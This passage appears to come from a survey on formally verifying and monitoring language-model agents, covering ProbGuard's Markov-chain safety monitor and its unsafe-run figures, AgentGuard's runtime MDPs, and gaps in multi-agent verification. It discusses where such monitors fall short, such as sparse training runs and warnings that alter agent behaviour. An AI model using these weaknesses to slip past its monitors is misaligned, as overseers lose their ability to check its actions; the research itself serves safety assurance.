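The language models in Gross and colleagues' study are much weaker than those of late 2026, so its failure rates are a poor guide to current agents. The method would work for any model that gives repeatable answers. But fixing the seed to make answers repeatable would be a weakness in a concurrent game, because an opponent who knew the seed could predict every move. The researchers could not check randomised behaviour because the software that ran the models did not output their probabilities.

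### Models learned from behaviour

Wang and colleagues instead learn a Markov chain from recorded runs. During later runs, ProbGuard finds the agent's current state in the chain and computes the probability that it will stay safe. If this falls below a threshold, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. For household tasks in a simulator, with an agent based on GPT-4o mini, the results were:

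| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stops the agent below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stops the agent below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warns the agent below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the stricter threshold prevented most unsafe behaviour but also most useful work. Warnings preserved far more of the useful work, though about one run in seven was still unsafe.

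Each chain came from only 30 runs. By the paper's calculation, the household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs to estimate the probability of staying safe to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. An event that happens in 9.5% of runs has a 5% chance of never appearing in a sample of 30. ProbGuard is therefore useful as an alarm, but its probabilities are not guarantees. Warnings also change what the agent does next, so a chain learned from runs without warnings may no longer describe the agent's behavior.

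In the paper's tests on self-driving software, which contained no language model, ProbGuard's results depended heavily on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.3, it warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds in advance and raised no false alarms. At 0.7, it warned up to 38.66 seconds in advance but also raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes learning an MDP while the agent is running. A developer lists the states and actions in a configuration file. AgentGuard then records each tool call, updates the transition probabilities and regularly uses Storm to compute figures such as the maximum probability of success. The paper demonstrates the idea on RepairAgent, a language-model agent that fixes software bugs with 14 tools, but doesn't measure how accurate the predictions are.

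The maximum probability of success may not be the right figure for predicting how often an agent will succeed, because an MDP leaves the choice of action open and the calculation assumes the best one. In Koohestani's illustration, after RepairAgent forms a hypothesis about a bug, it searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls 25% of the time. Suppose the first action leads to a fix with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.8. The maximum is 0.8, but the agent's actual chance of a fix is 0.75 · 0.4 + 0.25 · 0.8 = 0.5. To calculate the actual chance, AgentGuard would have to include the agent's action frequencies in the model, which would turn the MDP into a Markov chain.

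### From one agent to a team

All of these methods model a single agent or a single model's output. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) also uses Markov chains to study the reliability of language-model agents. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues found two studies that verify systems with several agents. One is AgentVerify, and the other checks how a language model divides tasks among robots in manufacturing. Both combine the agents into one automaton, and neither uses a logic of what coalitions can achieve or a game-theoretic solution such as an equilibrium.

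*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) points to the same gap for negotiation between language-model agents. Its software checks individual messages as the agents exchange them, which is fast enough for a running system but doesn't cover every way the negotiation could go. No published study appears to verify several language-model agents as a stochastic game, whether concurrent or turn-based.

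Dantas and colleagues see hidden information as a major obstacle, because language-model agents don't normally see each other's reasoning. They cite a proof that checking what a coalition can achieve is undecidable in general if its members see only part of the state and remember everything. This proof doesn't rule out checking one agent's fixed policy, with limited memory, against opponents who may know everything. An operator could build the MDP that these opponents face by asking the agent for its action in every state they can bring about, much as Gross and colleagues did for one agent. For problems that involve several agents' choices at once, Koohestani suggests adding stochastic games to AgentGuard and connecting it to PRISM-games.
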